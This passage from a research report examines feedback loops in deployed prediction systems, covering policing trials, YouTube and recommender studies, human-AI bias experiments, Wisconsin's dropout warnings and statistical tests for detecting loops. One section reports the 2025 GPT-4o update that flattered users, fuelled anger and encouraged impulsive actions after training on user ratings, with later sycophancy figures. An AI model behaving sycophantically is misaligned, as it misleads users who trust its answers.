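The result is much more precise for whole divisions than for the boxes. In Southwest, Black people made up 66.4% of arrests on analyst days and 67.3% on algorithm days. Treating each arrest as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the change from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to a rise of 3.3. Inside the boxes, the share was 69.6% on analyst days and 76.0% on algorithm days, with an interval from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 17. The trial could therefore have missed a sizeable shift in the places where the algorithm sent officers.

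Comparing shares also leaves out the number of arrests. In the Southwest boxes, arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158, although they fell slightly in the division as a whole. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and that the same underlying bias could affect both kinds of day.

More basically, the trial did not test whether patrols become more concentrated over long use. The analysts and the algorithm worked in the same divisions and used the same crime records. If officers found extra crime in a box on an algorithm day, that crime could influence both maps the next morning. Any bias that built up this way would affect both kinds of day and largely cancel out of the comparison. Detecting it would require assigning whole divisions to one method for years and tracking where their patrols went.

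The trial lasted less than eight months in each division, and its forecasts relied on burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, which should produce only a weak loop because victims usually report them. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted for forecasts based on arrests or crimes that police have discretion to pursue. The trial therefore doesn't contradict Lum and Isaac's simulation of drug policing in Oakland.

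It does offer some evidence on deterrence, which the policing simulations left out. With an average amount of patrolling, crime fell by 7.4% on algorithm days and 3.5% on analyst days. Only the first fall was statistically significant, and the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. An effect of this size would slow a feedback loop without reversing it. In the earlier example of two equal districts, deterring 7.4% of crime in district A would reduce the incidents logged there each month from 40 to about 37, still well above the 30 logged in district B.

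R Street, a US think tank, notes that several of the 2015 paper's authors had a financial stake in PredPol. Brantingham and Mohler worked on both papers. Independent evidence is scarce. R Street cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based forecasting. Only six met the review's strongest standard, which required a randomised field test that accounted for crime moving elsewhere.

Stand-alone forecasting programs have since become much less common. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020. According to R Street, SoundThinking took over the customers of PredPol's successor, Geolitica, and now offers forecasting as part of a wider set of police software. Some forces also combine predictions about places and people with facial recognition and body cameras. When officers receive a forecast alongside other information, its effect on patrols is harder to isolate.

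### Recommenders and their users' preferences

Most published research on reducing biases in recommender systems does not test what happens as a model keeps learning. Yet these systems ought to be easier to study, because they update often and platforms routinely run A/B tests, which randomly give users one of two versions.

Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers for *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* and found 24 that tested a remedy for bias while the model continued to update. Of these, 14 used only simulations, seven used only live A/B tests and three used both, so ten (42%) involved real users. Two of the simulation studies, including FairSense, were not about recommenders. The review also cites a survey of research on popularity bias, in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods only on fixed data.

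Only three of the ten live tests included any measure of fairness. The other seven measured only performance, such as how often people clicked, so they could not have shown whether a remedy made recommendations fairer. The lack of longer tests matters because, as Stoecker and colleagues note, in simulations some remedies work at first and then fail after repeated retraining.

An A/B test can also miss a loop for the same reason as the Los Angeles trial. If both versions retrain on clicks from all users, each learns from data the other helped create. Researchers call this symbiosis bias. Avoiding it requires keeping the two groups' training data separate, which leaves each version with less data.

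Outside researchers can see what people watched but not what they would have watched without the recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used automated accounts to create that comparison. The study selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of about 88,000 Americans, 93 of them from a group whose news viewing was mostly far-right and 32 from centrist viewers.

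For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The other three followed recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one chose at random from the sidebar and one chose at random from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. Homepage recommendations had the strongest moderating effect. The difference showed no sign of growing or shrinking over the 60 videos.

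In a second experiment, bots with far-right viewing histories switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. They lasted longer on the homepage, particularly for bots that had watched 120 far-right videos instead of 30.

These experiments test a feature loop, in which each video someone watches changes the record that YouTube uses to choose the next recommendations. A strong reinforcing loop should have drawn the recommendation-following bots towards more extreme videos, but they moved towards the centre. This is good evidence against such a loop on YouTube in the period studied. It is weak evidence about the years before 2019, because YouTube changed its algorithm substantially that year.

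The experiments could not detect an individual loop, in which recommendations change what people want, because bots have no opinions to change. The real viewers had used YouTube before and during the period covered by their records, so the viewer preferences that Hosseinmardi and colleagues measure may partly reflect earlier recommendations.

### People who learn from a biased model

Laboratory experiments can measure changes in people's judgement directly. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran a series with 1,401 participants in total. In the main experiment, people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy. The correct answer was "more sad" exactly half the time.

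Fifty people did this alone, and the researchers trained a neural network on their 5,000 answers. Fifty new people then did the same task, but after giving an answer they saw the network's and could change theirs. The table counts only the answers they gave before seeing the network's.

| Who judged the faces | Share judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First 50 people | 53% |
| Network trained on their answers | 65% |
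| New group of 50 people, before meeting the network | 50% |
| The same new group, in the last of six blocks with the network | 61% |

The network exaggerated the bias because only 63% of people's answers were correct. When a model can learn little from the faces, it can improve its score by favouring the more common label. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". It then gave that answer every time. When they used accurate labels and switched 3% of them to create the same 3-point bias, the network's bias was also 3 points. Taori and Hashimoto's image tagger labels every new photograph "nurse" for the same reason.

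People working alone tended to lose their bias with practice. The first group judged 57% of the faces "more sad" in the first quarter of the task and 52% after that. The network had learned from all their answers, including the early ones, and it brought the bias back in people who had overcome it.

The researchers repeated the chain with people in place of the network. The people who learned from the first group's answers judged 55% of the faces "more sad", and the next group, which saw those judgments, showed no significant increase in bias. Participants changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the network but only 11% of disagreements with a person.

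Participants' bias depended on both the answers and their apparent source. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, the bias still grew, but only to 55% by the last block. It reached a similar level when they presented human answers as coming from AI.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots went to the right. One algorithm overstated the share by 25 percentage points on average. It raised people's overestimates from 0.6 to 2.7 points, an increase equal to about a twelfth of the algorithm's error. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large relative to where people started.

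The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed White men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, and picked the White man 32% of the time before seeing such pictures and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%. The two groups had 100 people in total.

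These well-controlled experiments show how a model's bias can pass to people, but the researchers never trained a new model on the final participants' answers. The experiments therefore cover one pass from people to a model and back to other people, and they don't show whether the bias would keep growing. They also took place in short online sessions, and Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed to find out how long the effects last.

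### A ChatGPT update influenced by user ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which score answers for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users can favour agreeable answers.

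The tests before release mostly looked good. In A/B tests, which measure users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how they use the product, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. Because user approval helped both to train the model and to evaluate it, the evaluation was likely to reward the same sycophancy as the training.

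The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The account is valuable because it comes from the operator, which could see the training process and test results. But it was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, and the company did not publish figures for how much each contributed. According to a first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the cause was too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how users' interactions change over time.

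The incident also ended before anyone could observe a second round, in which users would have rated the more sycophantic answers and those ratings would have trained another model. Such a round might have reinforced the fault, because sycophantic answers increased people's trust in AI models, preference for them and dependence on them in a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, as summarised in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*.

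Sycophancy has continued since the update was withdrawn, and in more than one company's models. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 analysis by Anthropic, which ran an automatic classifier on conversations where people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. The classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures do not show whether user ratings caused the sycophancy.

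### School warnings that changed little

A prediction can also be accurate yet have almost no effect. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 students who received scores in eighth grade. Nearly 97% of the students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

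The state recommended that schools help high-risk students first. To test whether the label affected graduation rates, Perdomo and colleagues compared students whose adjusted scores fell just below the cut-off for high risk with students just above it. The two groups had nearly identical prospects, so a difference in their graduation rates would probably come from the label. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

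Among 1,888 Wisconsin students close to the cut-off, the high-risk label appeared to raise the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 11.6. Widening the range to include 3,461 students reduced the estimate to 2.4 points, and the interval still included zero. These figures are compatible with either a jump in graduation at the cut-off or no jump, although Farina and Perdomo cite Wisconsin as a place where a jump occurs.

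The comparison covers only students near the cut-off, so Perdomo and colleagues ran another test on the full data. They trained one model to predict graduation from students' characteristics and a second from the same characteristics plus the DEWS predictions. If the DEWS predictions had changed students' outcomes, the second model should have predicted graduation better. The two models performed almost identically, with AUCs of 0.862 and 0.863.

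This test works only if similar students received different predictions for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The researchers relied on the small changes in DEWS when the state retrained it each year, which may not have varied the predictions enough. The two tests therefore don't rule out a modest benefit, but neither gives clear evidence of one.

Schools may have done too little with the predictions. About two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that schools received no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores. The scores may also have added little to what schools could have known without them. Among the 11% of students rated most at risk by a model that used only facts about their schools and districts, 68% graduated. When individual details such as attendance and test scores were added,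 61% of the students identified graduated. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that finding help that works is a bigger obstacle than finding the students who need it.

DEWS also shows that miscalibration can be misleading evidence of a balancing loop. Students graduated much more often than their scores implied. Among White students with scores of around 35%, for example, about 80% graduated. Successful help would raise graduation rates above the scores, but this 45-point gap is far larger than any effect the cut-off comparison supports, so most of it probably has another cause.

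Any feedback loop would have been slow because the state trained each year's model on the five most recent groups of students whose graduation outcomes it knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 learned from students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. DEWS scores are available only from 2013–14, so even seven years later, two of the five groups in the training data predated the scores.

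### Why clean field evidence is rare

The cleanest test of a feedback loop would compare two similar places for years, one with the system and one without, and keep their data separate. Operators seldom leave such a comparison group. Wisconsin produced scores for students throughout the state, and Scotland made SPARRA scores available to GPs nationwide. An operator that believes its system helps people has a reason not to withhold it, and withholding it for only a few months would not reveal a slow loop.

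Researchers' limited access to deployed systems is a further obstacle. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had to build bots because they could not run YouTube's system with and without its recommendations. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the police introduced in 2012, scored residents on their risk of being involved in a shooting. According to R Street, an evaluation by the research organisation RAND found that people on an early version of the list were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. If arrests also raised people's scores, the list could have created a reinforcing loop. Outsiders could not check whether arrests had this effect because the city declined to disclose the variables behind the scores.

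Even an operator's full records omit many relevant outcomes. Police logs omit crimes that nobody reports or discovers, and Wisconsin did not systematically record what help students received after a warning. R Street cites a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, which found that they almost never matched a reported crime. Poor forecasts are the most likely explanation for so many misses, but the police log is not enough to determine how many predicted crimes went unreported or how many a patrol prevented.

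A long study may also outlast the system it tests. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol about seven years after its trial ended, and Wisconsin shut down DEWS before the students it scored in its final year could have finished high school.

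## Statistical tests that detect a feedback loop

A bank's fraud model may start to flag more payments because criminals have found a new method, because customers are shopping differently before a holiday, or because fraudsters are copying the payments that the model let through. Only the last is a feedback loop, and an ordinary drift detector cannot distinguish it from the others.

Drift detectors are unreliable even at detecting drift. They infer it from a model's statistics rather than observing it directly (*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, 2026). *What Changed?* (2026) compared standard detectors on data streams, including artificial ones with known changes. ADWIN, a popular detector, missed 60% of the changes in one stream and took between 56 and 5,320 cases to detect the changes it did find. Two others, DDM and EDDM, raised false alarms on unchanging data at every setting tried.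 Some detectors could avoid false alarms on unchanging data, but those that track a model's errors still raised alarms when only the mix of cases had changed, and retraining would then have been the wrong response.

A detector that looks for rising errors can also miss a reinforcing loop. Gower-Winter and colleagues ran DDM on simulated data with such a loop, and DDM never reliably detected it, because the loop can make a model's predictions more accurate. ADWIN detected all but the weakest loops when the model was driving them, but it would also have responded to a change with any other cause.

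The most direct way to find the cause is an experiment in which the operator changes some predictions at random and checks whether later data change in response.

### Adding noise to live predictions

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) presents a statistical test for feedback loops, devised for a search engine in which many predictive models feed into one another. In its hypothetical example, a classifier predicts whether a search result is news and has learned that news results get many clicks. If the search engine features the results that the classifier rates highly, those results get more clicks, and the classifier then rates them higher still.

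Engineers could switch the classifier off for a while and see what changes. But other software may depend on its output, and it may be unclear how the search engine should behave without it. Wager and colleagues leave the model running and alter its predictions slightly:

1. The model computes a prediction, ŷ, for each case.
2. The software draws a small random number, ν, and publishes ŷ + ν instead of ŷ.
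3. In the next period, the model computes a new prediction for the same case from the latest data.
4. An analyst checks whether the new predictions tend to be higher where the noise was positive.

Because the noise comes from a random number generator, it is unrelated to outside events. A busy news day, for example, affects results with positive and negative noise alike. If the next predictions correlate with the noise, the published predictions must have changed the data. The analyst doesn't need to know how, which helps when a system has too many connections to trace.

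In the simplest version, raising a published prediction by one unit raises the next prediction by β units. The estimate of β is the slope of an ordinary regression line:

β̂ = covariance of the next prediction with the noise / variance of the noise

With n predictions, its standard error is roughly

σ / (σν × √n)

where σν is the standard deviation of the noise and σ is the standard deviation of the next prediction. The estimate therefore improves with more noise, more predictions or less natural variation.

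The analyst can remove some of the natural variation, because a result that scores highly today will probably score highly tomorrow, with or without feedback. Wager and colleagues first subtract the value they would expect from the current prediction, so that σ measures only the remaining variation. If the current prediction accounts for three-quarters of the variance, σ halves and the test needs only a quarter as many predictions.

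### How many predictions the noise test needs

For an 80% chance of detecting feedback at the 5% significance level, the test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (σν² × β²)

predictions. Suppose the leftover variation has a standard deviation of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the true slope is 0.05. A typical nudge of 0.1 then moves the next prediction by only 0.005, which is tiny compared with the natural variation, so the test needs about 314,000 predictions.

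| Noise | True slope | Predictions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 314,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 78,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 78,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 1,256,000 |

A large search engine could collect this many predictions quickly. A police force that forecasts crime in 1,000 map squares each day would need at least 314 days, and probably longer, because forecasts for the same square on successive days are not independent.

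Larger noise can reverse fewer decisions in total because the test then needs fewer predictions. Suppose the original predictions follow a normal distribution centred on the decision threshold, with a standard deviation of 1. With noise of 0.1, the test would need 314,000 predictions and reverse about 3.2% of the decisions, or 10,000. With noise of 0.2, it would need only 78,000 predictions and reverse 6.3% of the decisions, or about 4,900. However, larger noise also reverses decisions further from the threshold, where the original predictions were more clear-cut.

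Wager and colleagues suggest choosing the noise according to the harm it could do. For example, if the harm depends on the largest change to any prediction, the software could change every prediction by the same small amount, randomly raising or lowering each one.

They also consider using the estimate of β to remove the feedback from later predictions. If this requires continued noise, it can add more error than it removes. For example, if the average squared prediction is 1, ignoring a slope of 0.05 adds 0.0025 to the average squared error, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.01. For a loop this weak, a short test would make more sense than permanent noise.

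### Assumptions of the noise test

The method assumes that feedback is additive, meaning that the next prediction equals what it would have been without feedback plus an amount that depends only on the prediction just published. The simple standard error also assumes that cases are independent. Patrols would break this assumption, because an officer sent to one square by the noise cannot be in another.

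In the linear setting, Wager and colleagues treat the model's weights as fixed, so their test suits loops in which a prediction changes the features of the same case, such as a search result's click rate. Other loops affect a model only when its developers retrain it. The noise added to each prediction then has a tiny effect on weights that all the cases share, and the regression would probably miss that effect.

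The test could also end too early. Noise in a patient's risk score might change the patient's care this month but not affect the hospital's records until next year.

### Feedback that is not proportional

A search engine may feature a result only when its score passes a threshold. Feedback would then jump at that point instead of rising steadily. To allow for this, Wager and colleagues replace the slope β with an unknown function, f, which gives the amount of feedback at each value of the published prediction. They compare each case's next prediction with the average for cases that had the same current prediction. The difference is

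f(ŷ + ν) − the average of f(ŷ + ν) over all possible noise + random error

They build f from a set of standard curves, adding a jump wherever they have reason to expect one, and use least squares to find each curve's weight. A jump affects the comparison only for cases close enough for the noise to carry them across it.

Any constant in f cancels out of this expression, so the test would detect nothing if publishing predictions raised every later prediction by the same amount.

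The pilot study used a classifier already in the search engine. Engineers were about to connect it more closely to other predictive systems and worried that this would create harmful loops. The researchers used about 100,000 records from old logs and did not add noise to live search results. They fitted the classifier to half the records and added artificial feedback to the other half over five simulated periods. About six rules increased a feature at random if it was already high and the classifier's published prediction was positive. These rules did not fit the method's additive assumption, which made the test demanding.

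The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, enough to move a prediction of 50% to about 52.5%. The estimated feedback had roughly the right shape. In six further simulations, each with 100,000 pairs of predictions and noise of 0.25, the method recovered five kinds of feedback and found almost none when none was present. The researchers had specified where the method should look for a jump, which an operator may not know in a real system. Because they had also created all the feedback themselves, the pilot doesn't show whether the search engine had a loop of its own.

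### Randomising the whole prediction

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test of whether predictions would change outcomes, which an organisation can run while collecting training data, before it builds a model. For each case, the organisation tosses a coin to choose a prediction of 0 or 1, acts on it and records the outcome. A chi-squared test then checks whether outcomes differ between the two groups by more than chance would explain.

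Existing predictions cannot replace random assignment, because patients whom doctors expect to die are sicker and will die more often even if the prediction has no effect.

Gower-Winter and Krempl derive a formula for the number of cases needed in each group:

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

Here s is the sum of the two outcome rates and d is the difference between them. If 40% of borrowers default after one prediction and 50% after the other, N is about 190. But the formula sets the expected test result at the threshold for significance, so a test of this size would detect the effect only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 390 borrowers in each group, or 780 in total. If the rates were 40% and 42%, the total would be about 19,000.

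The number of random predictions an organisation can make therefore limits what it can detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for the combinations of effects that are too small to detect with a given number of random predictions. They argue that if random predictions are too costly or unethical, and no other method can detect the effect, it may be inappropriate to use machine learning at all.

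The researchers knew of no dataset collected specifically to study this effect, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87).

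The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records and 9% of samples of 10,000. This was partly because clicks were rare. When the researchers discarded enough records to make clicks and non-clicks equally common, the test detected the effect in 23% of samples of 1,000, up from 5%. An item's position is not really a prediction, so these results are better evidence of how large a sample the test needs than of feedback in online shopping.

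The test covers only the first half of a loop, from the prediction to the outcome. It doesn't check whether the outcome later changes the model. It can also miss effects that cancel out, such as when a prediction makes half of borrowers more likely to default and the other half less likely.

Some systems already produce the necessary randomness. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) argues that operators whose AI systems select or generate content partly at random can use that variation to estimate the content's effects without a special experiment, provided they log two additional details of each interaction. Ensign and colleagues' correction for crime logs similarly requires the analyst to know each district's chance of a visit. Neither approach would work for a system that always makes the same choice in the same situation.

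*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for settings where predictions influence their own targets. These help an analyst who already believes there is such an influence to judge how precise an estimate is, but they aren't a method for discovering a loop.

### CheckerBoard detection

Predictions can change both which cases arrive and what happens to them. Fybish and Susnjak call a change in the mix of cases covariate shift, and a change in the relation between features and outcomes concept shift. The coin-toss test checks for changes in outcomes, while CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, which Gower-Winter and colleagues developed, checks for changes in how many cases of each kind there are.

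To test whether lending to creditworthy people encourages others like them to apply, a lender can stop using its model and divide applicants into two bands by income. It approves everyone in the upper band and refuses everyone in the lower band for the first 1,000 applications, does the opposite for the next 1,000, and keeps alternating. With several bands, a chart of the decisions by income and time looks like a checkerboard.

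Each block of 1,000 cases is a trial. The software measures how the density of each class changes between the first 100 cases of a trial and the last 100. It keeps one list of changes for cases that the pattern predicted correctly and another for cases that it predicted incorrectly. After all the trials, a Mann–Whitney U test checks whether the changes in one list tend to be higher than those in the other.

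The method separates performative drift from other drift by comparing the two lists. If loans attract similar applicants, creditworthy applicants become more common in whichever band the lender is currently approving, and the lists differ. If a factory closes and more people on low incomes apply, their numbers rise whether the lender is approving or refusing them, so the change affects both lists.

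Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on artificial data drawn from clusters of similar cases. Each cluster had a weight that determined how often its cases appeared, starting at a random value between 0 and 1. A prediction that matched the cluster's target raised this weight by a fixed step in a reinforcing loop and lowered it in a balancing loop. The table gives the share of 50 runs, each with 100,000 cases, in which the method reported a loop.

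| Step after each matching prediction | Balancing loop | Reinforcing loop in one class only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no loop) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The weakest loops produced no more alarms than having no loop. Across all the experiments, the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20%. The researchers describe this as low, but they tested two classes at a 1% significance level, so the rate should have been no more than about 2%. An operator would therefore need to confirm an alarm before acting on it.

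The method worked despite most of the outside changes that the researchers added, but not when sudden changes came more than once per trial. Gradual changes can also cause errors. If a group of similar cases moves from one band to another during a trial, the method may report a loop that doesn't exist or miss a real one. Longer trials give a loop more time to develop but also allow more time for such changes.

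### Results on real data with imposed loops

Gower-Winter and colleagues found no real dataset with known performative drift, so they imposed loops on three ordinary ones. They drew records repeatedly from each dataset and made a record more likely to appear again after a matching prediction. CheckerBoard detected nearly every loop in the water quality and loan data, except at the weakest setting. It did better there than on the artificial data, which they attribute to every run starting from the same distribution.

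Stronger loops could also explain the improvement. Each of the 4,269 loan records started with a weight of 1/4,269, so adding 0.001 made a record more than five times as likely to appear again. In the artificial data, where the average starting weight was 0.5, the same increase raised a cluster's weight by only about 0.2%. These results are therefore weak evidence that the method would find a subtle loop at a real lender.

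It failed completely on the third dataset, which contained credit card payments, because only 0.172% of them were fraudulent. At that rate, about 84% of windows of 100 payments contain no fraud, so there is almost nothing to compare. Fraud, serious illness and violent crime are rare, so this limitation affects many of the systems where a feedback loop would matter most.

The test also worked poorly alongside a live model. When the pattern handled every case, the test detected the loop in every run. Detection fell to 58% when a simple fixed rule handled a quarter of the cases, and to 4% when the rule handled half. The rule quickly stabilized the mix of cases, which left no drift to detect. CheckerBoard may therefore miss a loop that has been running for years. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest starting with the pattern alone and gradually handing cases over to the model.

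### What test predictions cost people

CheckerBoard gives each band both labels equally often, so about half of its predictions are wrong regardless of how common each class is. If a lender used it on 100,000 loan applicants, 80% of whom would repay, the lender would refuse about 40,000 people who would have repaid and approve about 10,000 who would default. A model with 90% accuracy would make 10,000 mistakes instead of 50,000.

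Applied to card payments, the pattern would let through about 86 of 172 frauds and block almost 50,000 genuine purchases. In a hospital, half the patients who needed a warning would not get one. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires deliberate misclassification and say that another is needed where this is infeasible or unethical.

The coin-toss test is also wrong about half the time, but it may need far fewer people. With 780 borrowers, enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points, it would make about 390 wrong predictions. Detecting a difference of two points would take many more borrowers and produce about 9,500 wrong predictions.

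The noise test in the earlier example would reverse about 10,000 of 314,000 decisions. Most would be close calls, but a close call can still matter a lot to the person affected. Randomisation is easiest to justify where either decision would be reasonable, such as when choosing which of two similar search results to put first.

### Looking for a loop in existing records

Methods that use only existing records don't expose anyone to a random decision, but they have to rely on assumptions about what a loop looks like. For example, the clinical test by Adam and colleagues checks for a rise in the share of deaths that a model predicted.

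In *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, Khritankov (2021) recommends that developers first check whether the training data come from people who see the predictions, then estimate how many users follow the predictions and how closely. If a loop seems possible, developers can simulate it before deployment. After deployment, they can keep retraining a simple baseline model and track its accuracy. Khritankov treats a rise in that accuracy over time as a warning sign.

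The reasoning comes from a simulation of a website that estimates house prices. A share p of users choose a price close to the estimate, and the rest use the true market price. The variance of the first group's prices around the estimate is s times the model's current squared error, so a smaller s means they follow the estimate more closely. The model then retrains on a log that contains these prices.

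If everyone uses the estimates and s is 0.3, the squared error falls by about 70% each time the log is completely replaced, although the model has learned nothing new about houses. If 70% of people use them, the error settles at 38% of its original level, by a similar calculation. In Khritankov's simulation, the model's apparent accuracy often rose towards 100%. A linear model that was initially less accurate than a more complex one overtook it after several rounds, so a loop can also mislead a developer choosing between models.

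As a rule of thumb, the checklist treats a loop as possible if p is above 0.5 and s is below 1. In the simulation with p at 0.75, accuracy approached 100% for the linear model when s was below 1.25, but for the complex model only when s was below 0.5. Khritankov's *Positive feedback loops lead to concept drift in machine learning systems* (2023) develops the idea by deriving conditions for a loop to occur and estimating how much drift it causes.

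*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning Systems* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) proves conditions under which prediction errors shrink towards zero or spread out without limit over many rounds. In simulations with linear models, the errors shrank when everyone followed the predictions exactly and spread out when everyone followed them very loosely. When only 10% of users relied on the predictions, the distribution of errors hardly changed, so a weak loop might leave no visible sign. The experiments used only two synthetic datasets, each with 2,000 records.

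Shrinking errors are ambiguous evidence of a loop. If house prices became easier to predict, the baseline's accuracy would rise without a loop. A balancing loop would usually lower accuracy, as when a hospital prevents the deaths that its model predicts. Khritankov supports the baseline check with the "no free lunch" theorem, but that theorem concerns average performance over all possible problems and doesn't imply that accuracy on one problem will stay constant.

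### Separating recommendations from preferences

In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) try to identify which ratings were influenced by a recommender, using a single table of ratings. They acknowledge that this is impossible without strong assumptions, because any rating could reflect either a person's own taste or a recommendation.

They assume that the recommender suggests items similar to those a user already likes, that users accept suggestions with a constant probability and that its influence is too weak to dominate the ratings. They also assume that it hardly changes each user's average rating or the overall spread of each item's ratings. The true ratings can then be broken down into patterns, such as a tendency for the same people to like several science-fiction films. If a pattern has a true strength of t, the recommender increases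 it to

t / (1 − αt²)

where α measures the recommender's influence. With α = 1, a pattern with a strength of 0.5 rises to 0.67, while one with a strength of 0.9 rises to 4.7. Recommendations therefore amplify strong patterns far more than weak ones. If o is the observed strength, the method recovers the true strength from

t = −1/(2αo) + √(1/(4α²o²) + 1/α)

Sinha and colleagues then compare the observed ratings with the reconstructed ones. They flag ratings that lie too far from the straight line expected without a recommender.

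| Ratings data | Known influence | Share of ratings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jester, a joke-rating site | No recommender | 4% to 5% |
| MusicLab, a music experiment | Download counts hidden | 11% |
| MusicLab | Download counts shown | 15% |
| Netflix | Recommender | 27% |
| MovieLens, a film-rating site | Recommender | 28% to 38% |

The order is encouraging, especially in MusicLab, where the method flagged more ratings when people could see which songs were popular. But it also flagged 11% of ratings when they could not, so a score above zero doesn't prove that a loop exists. The researchers were surprised that ratings of beer and wine scored higher than ratings of food, and suggest that shared features, such as a wine's age, may be responsible. If so, the method can flag ordinary agreement between people as a recommender's influence.

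Sinha and colleagues interpret Netflix's lower score as a sign that its recommendations matched users' tastes better than MovieLens's did. The score could also be lower because Netflix users followed recommendations less often, and it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Comparing the methods

The sample sizes below come from the examples and experiments above, so they are only a rough guide to what another system would need.

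| Method | What is randomised | Data needed | Delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drift detector | Nothing | A stream of new cases or errors | 56 to 5,320 cases for ADWIN in one benchmark | The cause of a change; loops that reduce errors |
| Noise test, Wager and colleagues | A small addition to each prediction | 314,000 predictions for a slope of 0.05 with noise of 0.1 | At least one round of new predictions | Slow loops; equal effects on every prediction; loops that work only through retraining |
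| Coin-toss test, Gower-Winter and Krempl | The whole prediction | 780 cases for a ten-point effect, 19,000 for a two-point effect | Until outcomes are known | Effects that cancel out; the return of outcomes to the model |
| CheckerBoard, Gower-Winter and colleagues | Nothing by chance; a fixed pattern replaces predictions | 100,000 cases in the experiments | Until the last trial ends | Weak loops; loops that have settled; rare classes |
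| Logged randomness, *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* | Choices that the system already makes partly at random | Detailed logs of each interaction | Until people respond | Effects of choices that never vary |
| Baseline check, Khritankov | Nothing | A baseline model's accuracy over time | Several rounds of retraining | Balancing loops; weak loops |
| Ratings analysis, Sinha and colleagues | Nothing | One table of ratings | None once ratings exist | Influence that doesn't fit the assumed recommender |

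Nobody yet knows how often these methods would miss a loop in a deployed system. Measuring that would require records from systems where researchers already know from an independent source whether a loop exists. The main tests of the noise method and CheckerBoard used loops that the researchers created, and simulated loops are usually simpler than real ones.

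## Monitoring a system in use

After finding a feedback loop, the operator still has to determine whether the model predicts well enough to keep. This requires continued checking while people act on the model's predictions, and their actions change the outcomes the operator can compare with those predictions.

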